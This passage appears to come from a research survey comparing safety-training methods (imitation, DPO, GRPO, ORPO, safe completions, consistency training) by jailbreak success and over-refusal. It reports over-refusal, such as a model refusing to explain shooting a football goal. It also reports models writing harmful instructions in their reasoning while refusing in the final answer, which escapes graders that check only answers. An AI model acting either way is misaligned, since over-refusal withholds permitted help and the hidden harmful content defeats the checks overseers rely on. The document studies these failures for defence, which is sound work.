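More than one of these patterns could appear. The immediate-answer test needs another control, because a student that has always reasoned before answering might do badly just because it was made to skip the reasoning. Training additional students on the same final answers without the chains of thought would measure that effect.

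The policy should also include at least one rule that no model could infer without being taught it, such as a ban on naming particular brands of lock while general advice about locks remains allowed. A rule against helping thieves may add nothing that a capable model couldn't work out by thinking. If a student trained on the lock rule applied it to encodings and languages missing from its training, and a student that had never learned the rule did not, longer thinking could not explain the difference.

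## Refusals learned from scored outcomes

Outcome-based training gives the model only a score for what it writes, with no refusal to copy, rejected answer to avoid or policy to recall. Policy-reasoning training uses such scores in its last stage, but developers can also make them the main source of a model's refusals. The model can then learn any behavior that scores well, including behavior the developers did not want.

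### Turning scores into training

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares several answers to the same request. The model writes a group of G answers, the grader gives them scores R₁…R_G, and each answer gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Each training step changes the model in proportion to the average of Aᵢ × ∇ ln P(yᵢ | x), which makes answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative advantages less probable. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the score a request should get, while GRPO uses the group's average. Both algorithms limit the size of each step, and developers usually add a KL penalty like the one in RLHF.

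Suppose the model writes eight answers to the wallet request. Six are refusals that score 1, and two contain pickpocketing tips and score 0.2. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.35:

| | Score | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the six refusals | 1 | 0.58 |
| Each of the two harmful answers | 0.2 | −1.73 |

The grader doesn't care which words a refusal uses, which avoids one fault of imitation. Take the three possible first words from the earlier examples, and treat each as a complete reply. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the average push on a word's raw score is its probability times the difference between its score and the average score, which is 0.4 here:

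| First word | Probability before training | Score | Average push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sorry" | 0.1 | 1 | +0.06 |
| "Unfortunately" | 0.3 | 1 | +0.18 |
| "Sure" | 0.6 | 0 | −0.24 |

Imitation made "Unfortunately" less likely, and DPO did not push it either way. Training on scored outcomes pushes it up the most, because the model already writes it more often than "Sorry". A word the model almost never writes gets almost no push, whatever its score. This is also why rewards rarely teach a model to recover from openings it has stopped using.

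### Eight refusals and no signal

If all eight answers are refusals that score 1, or if all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the request. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, prove this and therefore leave out prompts on which the model always succeeds or always fails.

When the score measures only safety, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on every harmful prompt. Because identical scores give zero signal, harmful prompts alone can't correct the model or favor a considered refusal over a reflexive one. Harmless prompts can correct the model, provided that it still answers some of them. If seven attempts at a harmless request are refusals that score 0.1 and one is a helpful answer that scores 0.9, the helpful answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each refusal gets −0.38. If all eight attempts are equally unhelpful refusals,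 the signal is zero again. Including harmless prompts from the start is therefore safer than adding them after the model has begun to refuse everything.

### A small model trained on two scores

Kim and colleagues built their method, TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), around this problem. They started from a Qwen chat model with 1.5 billion parameters, gave it a short stage of imitation on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and then used GRPO with a different score for each kind of prompt:

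score on a harmful prompt = format × safety

score on a harmless prompt = format × helpfulness

The format term is 1 if the model marks where its reasoning starts and ends, and 0 otherwise. A moderation service rates the answer from 0 to 1 on several kinds of harm. The safety score is 1 if the highest rating is below 0.1, and 1 minus that rating otherwise. A general-purpose reward model scores helpfulness.

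Kim and colleagues added the 0.1 threshold to give the model more freedom to explore. It also keeps GRPO from exaggerating tiny differences in harm ratings. GRPO's formula divides by the standard deviation however small it is, so without the threshold, if seven refusals had a harm rating of 0.01 and an eighth had 0.02, the seven would each get an advantage of 0.38 and the eighth would get −2.65, as if it had been a serious failure.

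The training set had 2,000 prompts. The harmful ones included attacks that a search program had found against the model after its imitation stage. The rest were split evenly between ordinary requests and "ambiguous" requests that look harmful but aren't. Including the ambiguous ones reduced over-refusal without making the model less safe.

When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly reached its maximum and the answers became much shorter. The resulting model refused to explain how to shoot a goal in football, after reasoning that instructions might lead to injuries. In a more extreme case, some examples in the imitation stage contained no reasoning, and reinforcement learning amplified that pattern until the model skipped its reasoning and gave a stock refusal to the same question.

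The imitation stage also worked better when it was brief. A longer stage with a higher learning rate produced more confident reasoning, but after reinforcement learning the model had a worse balance between safety and over-refusal. Kim and colleagues think heavy imitation left the model with too few different answers to try. This fits how GRPO works, since it relies on differences between the answers in a group.

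### Four methods on the same prompts

Kim and colleagues compared TARS with imitation, DPO, and reinforcement learning without reasoning. All four used the same prompts and a similar amount of computing power. The imitation model copied eight DeepSeek-R1 answers per prompt, including their reasoning. The DPO model learned from pairs ranked by the TARS score, with an imitation term added to the loss. They ran each method five times, varying the share of harmful prompts in the data from 10% to 90%.

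Four attacks on HarmBench tested the models' safety: two search programs that optimize the prompt against the model, an automated rewording attack and a set of persuasive rewordings. XSTest's safe prompts tested for over-refusal. Averaged over the four attacks, TARS had the best balance between safety and over-refusal, followed by reinforcement learning without reasoning and then imitation with reasoning. Raising the share of harmful prompts made both reinforcement-learning models safer but had little effect on the other two.

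The ranking changed with the attack, however. Imitation with reasoning was safer than reinforcement learning without reasoning against optimized strings, and less safe against automated rewording. Kim and colleagues give exact figures on these two attacks for TARS and imitation, using models trained on equal shares of harmful and harmless prompts:

| | TARS | Imitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimized strings: responses that kept the reasoning format | 68.7% | 91.9% |
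| Attack success among those responses | 7.2% | 17.3% |
| Automated rewording: responses that kept the reasoning format | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| Attack success among those responses | 5.6% | 27.0% |

The optimized strings often broke TARS's reasoning format because Kim and colleagues aimed them at the point where the reasoning begins. Even when the format broke, attacks succeeded less often against TARS (16.2%) than against the imitation model (21.1%).

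This is some of the best evidence that the training method matters, since the base model and prompts were the same. But the models learned from different answers. The imitation model copied DeepSeek-R1's answers, which weren't selected for safety, while TARS learned to favor whichever of its own answers the grader scored higher. Kim and colleagues partly addressed this by sampling 16 DeepSeek-R1 answers and keeping the eight with the best scores, and imitation still did worse. All of the results come from one very small model.

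The benefit of reasoning is easier to isolate, because TARS and the version without reasoning used the same algorithm and the same scores. TARS did better at every mix of prompts, and the scores can't explain that advantage. Reasoning can't explain all of TARS's advantage over imitation, because the model trained by imitation also reasoned. TARS reasoned for longer about less clear-cut requests, averaging 290 tokens on requests for hate speech and 457 on requests for advice that might need a professional.

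### Harm that the score doesn't count

TARS's safety score covers only the final answer. Kim and colleagues also evaluated only the final answer when a response followed the format that separates reasoning from the answer. In one attack, the model wrote the requested instructions in the space for reasoning and then refused in its answer. The evaluation counted this as a successful defense, though the attack would have succeeded if the user could see the reasoning.

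Responses like this are fairly common in reasoning models. In *Beyond Safe Answers*, Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave StrongREJECT's harmful requests to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In 25.2% of the responses, unsafe reasoning came before a safe answer, while safe reasoning led to an unsafe answer only 1.3% of the time. If only the final answer were scored, the 25.2% would get a perfect score.

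Scoring the reasoning as well would help, but automatic graders are worse at it. Yun and colleagues compared six graders with human labels on responses to 100 prompts:

| | Accuracy on answers | Accuracy on reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 85% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 87% | 63% |
| Moderation service | 70% | 65% |

The moderation service, the type of grader that supplied TARS's safety score, was the least accurate of the six graders at judging answers. Such mistakes make a test score wrong, but they matter more in outcome-based training because the model can learn to produce the kind of answer that the grader misjudges.

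### How well the examples fit the model

*Beyond SFT*, from December 2025, compares reinforcement learning and imitation on larger reasoning models. Both methods used prompts from STAR-1, a safety dataset whose example answers came from DeepSeek-R1. The imitation models were trained to copy those answers. The reinforcement-learning models wrote their own, and a general reward model scored the reasoning and answer together. Their training algorithm was REINFORCE++, which also works without PPO's second network.

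The comparison also included imitation on two other datasets. AttaQ and AIR-Bench are safety tests, both scored from 0 to 1, and higher is safer:

| | DeepSeek 7B: AttaQ | DeepSeek 7B: AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B: AttaQ | Qwen3-8B: AIR-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before safety training | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Imitation, SafeChain data | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Imitation, R2D-R1 data | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
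| Imitation, STAR-1 data | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

Reinforcement learning scored highest everywhere, but its lead over imitation on the same prompts was only 0.02 to 0.07. The choice of dataset changed imitation's scores by up to 0.39, so comparing reinforcement learning only with SafeChain would make the training method seem much more important than it was.

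How well imitation worked also depended on whether the examples suited the model. STAR-1 raised the DeepSeek model's AttaQ score by 0.39, but it raised the score of IBM's Granite model, which has a different architecture and pretraining, by only 0.02. Granite had less to gain because it was safer to begin with, but the DeepSeek model still ended up with the higher score. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between Granite and answers written by DeepSeek-R1, and they show that even the less predictable parts of those answers were easier for the DeepSeek model to predict than for Granite. Reinforcement learning did better than imitation on Granite in most categories of harm. This is consistent with a mismatch, since a model that learns from its own answers doesn't have to adopt another model's style.

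Reinforcement learning also preserved mathematical ability. On a set of competition problems, the DeepSeek model scored 46.3% before either kind of training, 46.9% after imitation on STAR-1 and 49.5% after reinforcement learning. So the safety gains didn't come from a general collapse in ability like the one in Kim and colleagues' harmful-only run.

*Beyond SFT* doesn't report over-refusal or results on targeted attacks. AIR-Bench measures how often the model refuses, so a model can improve its score just by refusing more. The experiment is good evidence that imitation is more sensitive to its data, but weak evidence about whether either method's refusals hold up when a user rewords the request.

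### Refusals that depend on the chat format

Liu and colleagues tested a change to the chat template that leaves the user's words the same. Chat software wraps each request in a template of marker tokens, role labels and sometimes a standing instruction. A model trained to refuse only inside the template might learn to refuse partly because the template is there. The finding that inserting marker tokens can restore refusals late in an answer is consistent with this.

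They measured how many percentage points of defense success a model lost when they removed the template, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. Defense success is the share of harmful requests that don't get a harmful answer, so a smaller loss is better:

| | Imitation | GRPO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek 7B | 12.8 | 6.5 | 17.4 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 7.6 | 11.7 | Not reported |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.8 | 13.5 | Not reported |

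Neither imitation nor reinforcement learning did consistently better. On the 7-billion-parameter model, imitation fell between two reinforcement-learning algorithms that used the same reward. On the 14-billion-parameter model, GRPO lost more than imitation. The smaller difference on Qwen3-4B could easily be chance, because three imitation runs on a related model, identical except for their random seeds, lost between 21.1 and 25.3 points. Imitation and reinforcement learning also used different prompts, so even the larger gaps may not come from the training method.

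Reward-trained models also learned a shortcut based on wording. Liu and colleagues took 150 harmful requests and wrote a harmless twin for each, keeping the words that had most influenced the refusal. The 7-billion-parameter GRPO model defended against 98.7% of the harmful requests, but it also failed to fully answer 94.7% of the harmless twins. It behaved much like the wording rule in the earlier 2,000-prompt example, even though it had learned from scores and reasoned before every answer.

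The training record suggests how this happened. For about the first 40 steps, the reward rose quickly and the model became more dependent on the template. Over the next 60, that dependence decreased while over-refusal kept growing. After that, nearly every answer scored close to 1, so the training signal faded, as the advantage formula predicts, even though the model's rule was still wrong.

Liu and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to add harmless twins to the training prompts, with a score for answering them helpfully. The other was a consistency term, which hides the template from the model and trains it to give the same answer y anyway:

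L_consistency = −ln P(y | request with the template hidden)

During reinforcement learning, this applied only to answers that a judge had rated as safe. These are the results for GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model, with over-refusal averaged over three tests:

| | Points lost without the template | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO alone | 6.5 | 74.3% |
| With harmless twins | 12.9 | 28.7% |
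| With the consistency term | 2.6 | 70.0% |
| With both | 3.6 | 31.0% |

Adding harmless twins of the harmful prompts greatly reduced over-refusal but doubled the model's dependence on the template. The model seems to have relied more on this other shortcut because alarming words no longer reliably indicated a harmful request. Both remedies were necessary, and both also helped models trained by imitation.

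TARS also became less safe without the template. In Liu and colleagues' tests of a 7-billion-parameter version, its defense success rate was 79.0% with the template, compared with 99.9% for GRPO alone, and dropped 15.2 points without it. Its over-refusal rate was only 12.3%, and the balance between safety and over-refusal differed greatly between the two reward-trained models.

Against prompt attacks on 100 harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter models had these attack success rates:

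| | Automated rewording | Automated rewording with a search tree | Optimized strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 30% | 14% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4% | 2% | 16% |
| Imitation with both remedies | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Reinforcement learning with both remedies | 0% | 2% | 5% |

As in Kim and colleagues' experiments, the model trained with reinforcement learning resisted rewording much better than the one trained by imitation. Some of that advantage may come from caution, since the GRPO model had a much higher over-refusal rate than the imitation model (74.3% against 48.7%). But the version with both remedies refused far fewer harmless requests and was at least as resistant to rewording, so a model can do well on this test without refusing indiscriminately. Optimized strings worked better against the reinforcement learning model than against the imitation model until Liu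 and colleagues added the remedies.

### Scoring the answer instead of the refusal

A score for safety alone treats a bare refusal and a refusal with useful alternatives as equally good. OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced in August 2025, separates them. It builds on deliberative alignment but changes the score in the reinforcement-learning stage to

r = h × s

where s is how well the answer complies with the safety policy and h is how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation makes s zero, and a borderline one only lowers it. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a clear explanation and safe alternatives. With made-up scores, the wallet request might look like this:

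| Answer | h | s | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pickpocketing tips | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A refusal that suggests learning sleight of hand as a performer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

If responses are also scored for usefulness, a group of eight refusals no longer ties when one is more useful than the rest. Training can then penalize a reflexive refusal even on a harmful prompt, which isn't possible with a safety score alone.

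Yuan and colleagues also wanted to make safety depend less on guesses about the user's intent. In their example, o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model trained to refuse, fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material but refused a slightly more suspiciously worded request for the same information. GPT-5, trained with safe completions, withheld the details even when the request sounded innocent. The new policy's test is whether the answer would make harm materially easier, which depends on the answer rather than on how the request sounds. Intent still matters only when the user states a wish to cause harm, in which case the model should refuse even general information.

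Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear, and left safety about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts. On malicious prompts, it made safe answers more helpful by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. In a second comparison, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 on malicious ones, but this result is less informative because the two models differ in many other ways.

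People who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated answers to a further sample of 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior:

| | Rated safe | Judged the more helpful of the two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also less serious. An automatic grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers to biology prompts with potential for misuse as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. An attack success rate that counts every unsafe answer equally would not show this improvement.

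The controlled experiment kept the general method but changed the goal of the training, and this changed how the model handled requests with unclear intent. So what the scores rewarded matters, as well as the fact that the model learned from them. The prompts came from ordinary use rather than from a program searching for weaknesses, so the results don't show how well safe completions resist a determined attacker.

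OpenAI adopted the method for every GPT-5 model, both reasoning and chat, according to the system card that documents the models' safety testing. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work on safe answers that include explanations and offer alternatives. Its own approach keeps the model's decision to refuse and changes only what the refusal contains.

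## Comparisons that hold data and model fixed

OpenAI tested safe completions by training two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training. Comparisons between training methods are rarely that clean. A model trained by imitation and a model trained on preferences usually differ in other ways that also affect refusals, and a fair test would keep these the same:

| What should match | Why a mismatch misleads |
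| --- | --- |
| Base model | Some base models refuse more than others before any safety training |
| Prompts | One method may train on disguised requests that the other never sees |
| Answer text | Answers with reasons can teach more than stock refusals |
| Amount of training | A method may look weak because its training stopped early |
| Reasoning at answer time | A model that reasons first has more computation to work with |
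| Over-refusal | A model can resist more attacks just by refusing more of everything |

Researchers can't set over-refusal in advance, because it is a result of training, but they can report it alongside attack success.

Whether training methods produce different results can depend on the amount of training. Vennemeyer and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on the same harmless data with six objectives. The results grouped mainly by model after 25,000 tokens, but had begun to group by objective by 400,000 tokens.

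Chance also affects measured robustness. The 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* included pairs that differed only in the order of their post-training examples. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 67% of these pairs, partly because a model's answers vary from one sample to the next. The order of examples also accounted for about 19% of the variation in how often attacks worked. A gap of a few points between two single training runs is therefore weak evidence that their training methods differ in robustness.

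### Three kinds of training on three base models

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) came closer to a fair test than most. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: imitating plain answers, imitating answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is harmful, and ORPO, which adds a contrast with a rejected answer.

They tested the models on WildJailbreak's 2,000 disguised harmful requests and on 420 prompts from StrongREJECT. The StrongREJECT prompts came in seven forms (plain requests, four kinds of framing and two kinds of encoding), with 60 prompts in each. They measured over-refusal with XSTest's 250 safe prompts.

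| | WildJailbreak attack success | StrongREJECT attack success | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, before training | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, imitation | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, imitation with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, before training | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, imitation | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, imitation with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
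| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, before training | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, imitation | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, imitation with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO had the lowest attack success on both tests for all three models, although on Qwen it beat reasoning on StrongREJECT by only half a point. Extra caution can't explain its advantage over plain imitation, because imitation refused more safe prompts on every model. The comparison with reasoning varied by model. ORPO did better on all three measures on Llama, but on Gemma it refused 31.6% of safe prompts, while the model that reasoned refused 0.8%.

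That last gap may be somewhat exaggerated. Nguyen and colleagues counted refusals on XSTest by searching for stock phrases, so they would have missed refusals that were worded unusually.

The benefit of reasoning depended on the test. On Llama, it cut attack success from 34.3% to 6.7% on StrongREJECT, but only from 47.8% to 45.3% on WildJailbreak, a difference small enough to be chance. After plain imitation, Llama was very weak against some of StrongREJECT's framings, with role-play succeeding 65% of the time. Reasoning cut the success rates of role-play and a similar attack to between 10% and 17%.

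The StrongREJECT attacks use a few fixed templates, which a model may easily recognize as disguises once it has restated the request. WildJailbreak's disguises are more varied and often change the apparent purpose of the request. In one example, the reasoning-trained Llama was asked for social media posts hinting at a damaging rumor. In its reasoning, it classified the request as creative and persuasive writing and judged it safe, then complied. As with o1-preview and past-tense requests, reasoning seems to help less when a request can be read as harmless.

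### What else differed

The comparison between the two kinds of imitation is cleaner. Both used the same loss, with 16,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. They differed in the reasoning, which came from GPT-4o. This changed the text that the models copied and gave them more computation before each answer. Since both models learned by imitation, the drop from 34.3% to 6.7% is better evidence that the examples matter than that the training method does.

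ORPO's advantage is harder to interpret because it was trained on different data. ORPO needs rejected answers, so Nguyen and colleagues matched the BeaverTails prompts with the original dataset to build a training set of 11,179 prompts. This set apparently left out the Alpaca prompts, so ORPO would have trained on nearly three times as many safety examples as the other methods and no general instructions.

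ORPO training also took fewer steps. At the batch size that Nguyen and colleagues report for Llama and Gemma, three passes through the data take about 470 steps for imitation and 260 for ORPO. So the concentration on safety might explain ORPO's lead, but the total amount of training doesn't.

A cleaner test would train a model to imitate the preferred answers from ORPO's 11,179 prompts. If that model did nearly as well as ORPO, most of ORPO's advantage would come from the prompts; if it did much worse, the advantage would come from the rejected answers.

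Nguyen and colleagues left out reinforcement learning because the model would generate new training data as it learned, so the methods would no longer share the same data. That choice is reasonable, but it means we can't tell from their study how outcome-based training ranks against the other methods. Kim and colleagues included it in their matched comparison, but they tested only one very small model.

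Other experiments suggest that preference optimization doesn't always help. Meade and colleagues found no advantage for DPO over imitation when they trained one small model on the same data. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to teach a 1-billion-parameter Portuguese model to refuse. In one, the model learned to tell preferred from rejected answers almost perfectly in training, but when it wrote its own answers, it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The developers think the dataset was too small to overcome the model's strong tendency to comply.

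### How much the base model mattered

Plain imitation led to StrongREJECT attack success of 34.3% on Llama and 7.4% on Qwen. This table compares that spread between base models with the spread between training methods on a single model, in percentage points:

| | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between methods, Llama | 33.1 | 26.0 |
| Between methods, Gemma | 31.0 | 40.8 |
| Between methods, Qwen | 3.6 | 17.8 |
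| Between base models, plain imitation | 26.9 | 12.5 |

On StrongREJECT, changing the base model mattered about as much as changing the method on Llama or Gemma, and far more than changing the method on Qwen. On WildJailbreak, the method mattered more, but the difference between methods comes mainly from ORPO and may partly reflect ORPO's different prompts.

Qwen was safer to begin with, but its starting point doesn't explain the whole difference. Imitation cut Llama's StrongREJECT rate by about half and Qwen's by more than three quarters. It is also unclear whether Qwen started as a true base model. Nguyen and colleagues say they trained all three from base models, but they also describe Qwen3-8B as a reasoning model with a thinking mode, which they turned on for the reasoning examples and off for the other two methods. Some of Qwen's robustness may therefore come from training before the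 experiment.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* offers stronger evidence on this point because all 150 models had the same kind of safety training. The researchers used 25 sets of pretraining data, three pretraining runs on each set and two post-training runs on each base model. The choice of pretraining data accounted for about 49% of the variation in how often attacks worked, and differences between runs on the same data accounted for another 32%. These estimates are imprecise (the first could be from 12% to 70%), and the models had only 1 billion parameters. But they suggest that two developers who used the same safety training could still get noticeably different refusals.

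The pretraining run mattered even more for which attacks worked. To measure this, the researchers compared the share of answers that weren't refusals, prompt by prompt. After correction for sampling noise, the correlation between two models was:

- 0.984 if they came from the same pretraining run
- 0.811 if they came from different runs on the same data
- 0.779 if their pretraining data differed too

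Even repeating a pretraining run with the same random seed raised the correlation to only 0.844, because small variations in hardware computation can make two runs diverge. The most effective attack template was the same for only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. A comparison on one base model may therefore be reliable for that model but a poor guide to others.

*Beyond SFT* found a similar interaction between base model and training data in reasoning models.

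### Different directions and circuits

Nguyen and colleagues also compared the trained models internally. They computed each model's refusal direction as the difference in means over 256 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. All three training methods moved this direction away from the base model's, but in different ways. On all three base models, the directions from plain imitation and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning. In Gemma's later layers, for example, the cosine similarity between the imitation and ORPO directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72.

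The strength of the direction also differed. In Llama and Qwen, it peaked partway through the network after training with plain imitation or ORPO, but rose gradually after training with reasoning. Timing may partly explain this, because a model that reasons before it answers hasn't yet written its conclusion when it finishes reading the request, so it may have less of a refusal signal at that point.

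To find the parts of the model that cause refusals, Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on a harmful request, replaced the activations of one component with those from a harmless request, and measured the change in its output:

effect = [D(patched) − D(harmful)] / [D(harmless) − D(harmful)]

D is the raw score of the most likely refusal token minus the raw score of the most likely compliant token. Suppose D is 4 on the harmful request, −4 on the harmless one and 0 after the replacement. The effect is (0 − 4) / (−4 − 4) = 0.5, so this component accounts for half of the difference. A negative effect means the component was suppressing refusal.

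The components were attention heads and MLPs, the blocks that process each token's activations separately. The results varied with both the training and the base model:

| | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | ORPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | One attention head holds refusal back (−0.33) | One MLP dominates (+0.90) | Effects spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma | Similar effects in all components | Uneven effects, mostly in MLPs | Similar effects in all components |
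| Qwen | MLPs dominate | MLPs dominate, and one holds refusal back (−0.36) | MLPs dominate |

Reasoning produced a recognizably different pattern on each model, which supports the claim that what a model trains on changes how it computes a refusal. However, some rankings of individual components were unstable. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the new rankings for Gemma had an average correlation with the original of 0.93 after reasoning, but only 0.45 after imitation and 0.39 after ORPO. We would expect such low correlations if many components have similar effects, but they make any list of Gemma's most important components unreliable.

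They also argue that these circuits explain which attacks work. In their explanation, attention heads are sensitive to wording, so models that rely on them for refusal are vulnerable to reframing. Llama fits this explanation, since plain imitation left it with an influential attention head and a weakness to role-play. Gemma doesn't fit it. Imitation and ORPO both gave Gemma similar effects across all its components, yet StrongREJECT attacks succeeded 31.0% of the time after imitation and never after ORPO.

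Qwen resisted framings but was weak against encodings, and Nguyen and colleagues connect this to its reliance on MLPs. Even after ORPO, one encoding succeeded on 11 of 60 requests, accounting for most of the 16 successful StrongREJECT attacks on that model. But encodings had already succeeded more than 70% of the time before training. Qwen may simply be better at reading encoded text, just as GPT-4 was better at it than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

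With only three base models, this pattern could easily be a coincidence. A stronger test would be to change the circuit in one model and check whether that model's weakness to a particular kind of attack changes as predicted.

### The claimed three-way trade-off

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods achieves all three desirable properties: refusal that does not depend on a few components, steering towards safety that does not damage the model's other abilities, and refusals that developers can correct with small, local edits.

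They tested the second property by adding a multiple of the refusal direction to the activations. These are the results for Gemma and Qwen at the highest strength, on a sample of WildJailbreak and 200 general-knowledge questions:

| | Attack success | Knowledge questions correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, imitation | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
| Gemma, imitation with reasoning | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
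| Gemma, ORPO | 3.2% → 2.8% | 45.0% → 47.0% |
| Qwen, imitation | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, imitation with reasoning | 32.4% → 30.8% | 64.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% |

Steering at half that strength reduced Llama's knowledge scores to between 0% and 4% after all three kinds of training. Steering hardly changed Gemma's scores after any of them. So whether steering damages a model's abilities seems to depend more on the base model than on the training method.

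Attack success also depends on which layers are steered. The Qwen results in the table come from steering the layers where the refusal direction was strongest. When Nguyen and colleagues instead steered the layers with the largest causal effects, attack success for the ORPO version fell from 18.8% to 8.4%, and its knowledge score stayed at about 57%.

Gemma trained with ORPO comes close to all three properties. Its refusals are spread over many components, and steering didn't damage its knowledge. Steering it away from refusal cut over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while attack success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. Nguyen and colleagues say its over-refusal violates the second property, but refusing safe prompts is different from losing other abilities under steering. The model falls short more clearly on the third property, because editing a single attention head made over-refusal slightly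 worse.

The trade-off therefore describes nine trained models and depends on how strictly one defines each property. It isn't evidence that a better method can't achieve all three. It is also weak evidence about how models handle reframing, since a model could lack all three properties and still refuse every reworded request.

### Seven models with three labels

Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, compared seven released models that their developers had trained with imitation, DPO or RLHF. They used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and switched parts of the prompt on and off. One part was an instruction template telling the model to open with an agreeable phrase if it knew the answer, and another was an attack, such as encoding the request.

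These are the success rates for encoded requests with the template:

| | Training label | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna | Imitation | 8.3% |
| Mistral, constitutional data | Imitation | 85.2% |
| Zephyr | Imitation | 96.2% |
| Zephyr | DPO | 11.7% |
| Mistral, Anthropic-style principles | DPO | 8.3% |
| Llama 2 | RLHF | 23.1% |
| Llama 3 | RLHF | 1.5% |

Vicuna learned by imitation and did as well as the better DPO model, even though comparing the two versions of Zephyr makes DPO look extremely effective. Results for models that learned by imitation ranged from 8% to 96%, so the training method alone is little help in predicting how such a model will do.

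The two Zephyr models aren't a matched pair either. The DPO version is the imitation version trained further with DPO, so the two differ in the amount of training as well as the kind. The "RLHF" label is also incomplete, because both Llama models were first trained by imitation.

Even the gap between the Zephyr models depended on the template. Without it, encoded requests almost never succeeded against either model, but that may be because the models couldn't read the encoding, not because they refused. With an attack that added a string of tokens to the request, removing the template lowered the success rate from 95% to 54% for the imitation version but raised it from 19% to 33% for the DPO version. The gap shrank from 76 points to 21 without any change to either model. Machado and colleagues conclude that a single attack success rate is a poor basis for comparing methods.

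### Training on plain and disguised requests together

A rival explanation is that a model's resistance to disguised requests depends more on whether its training included enough of them than on whether it copied refusals or learned from preferences.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested a kind of training built around this idea. Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one. In the simplest version, the model writes a refusal y to a plain harmful request, and then training minimizes

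−ln P(y | disguised version of the request)

This is ordinary imitation training, except that the model imitates its own responses. Irpan and colleagues collected between 830 and 1,330 examples for each model, keeping only requests that the model refused when they were stated plainly but answered when they were disguised.

They also trained the models on disguised requests in three other ways. One copied refusals from an older model. DPO preferred the model's own refusal over its own harmful answer. The last used no answers at all, and instead pushed the activations at the end of the disguised prompt towards those for the plain prompt. These are the attack success rates on ClearHarm, a separate set of harmful requests, along with the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that Gemini still answered:

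| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Harmless requests answered by Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 88.8% | 76.4% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Copying its own refusals | 33.7% | 11.0% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| Copying an older model's refusals | 3.9% | 6.1% | 11.2% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 20.8% | 5.6% | 3.5% | 63.8% |
| Matching activations | 72.4% | 56.3% | 52.2% | 95.2% |

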